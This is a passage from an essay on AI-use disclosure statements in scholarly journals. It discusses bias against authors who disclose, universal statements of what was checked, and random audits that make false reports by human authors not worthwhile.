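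Disclosure also exposes honest authors to prejudice. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that disclosing AI translation may reveal that authors aren't native English speakers, and suggest hiding that part of the statement during peer review. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (2026), Turner expects reviewers to suspect authors who admit using AI and to disbelieve those who deny it, though he requires disclosure from his own students. He agrees with the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which doesn't require AI disclosures but expects authors to describe any AI used in the research in their methods. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), by contrast, treats hiding AI use to avoid colleagues' criticism as the outcome to prevent "at all costs".

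An author who lists unchecked claims also risks having a reviewer seize on them. Journals could reduce both problems by asking every author what they checked and what they didn't, whether or not they used AI. Turner points out that people also cite the wrong papers and misspecify their models. If everyone had to answer, a statement would no longer suggest that a paper involved AI. The question would also stay useful if nearly all writing came to involve AI, whereas Turner expects a yes-or-no declaration to become even less informative in that case. This would mean extra work for authors who have never used an LLM, and some of them will resent it.

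No disclosure format prevents an author from lying. Ruiz could claim that Berg had recalculated 30 readings when Berg had recalculated none. But an editor could ask to see Berg's calculations, whereas an assurance that the authors "verified all content" is too vague to disprove. Hidden AI use is even harder to establish. As Turner notes, a detector cannot show whether someone got an argument from an LLM and then wrote every sentence themselves.

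De Bie reports that Springer plans to require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. BMJ Group's experience suggests that a compulsory question will not be enough. Journals could instead pick accepted papers at random and ask the authors for evidence of the checks they reported. In Ruiz's case, being honest means losing one month and being caught lying means losing 20, so lying is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes 5 percent. A journal that audited one paper in ten and exposed three quarters of the false reports among the papers it audited would raise that chance to 7.5 percent, without having to find out whether anyone had used an LLM.
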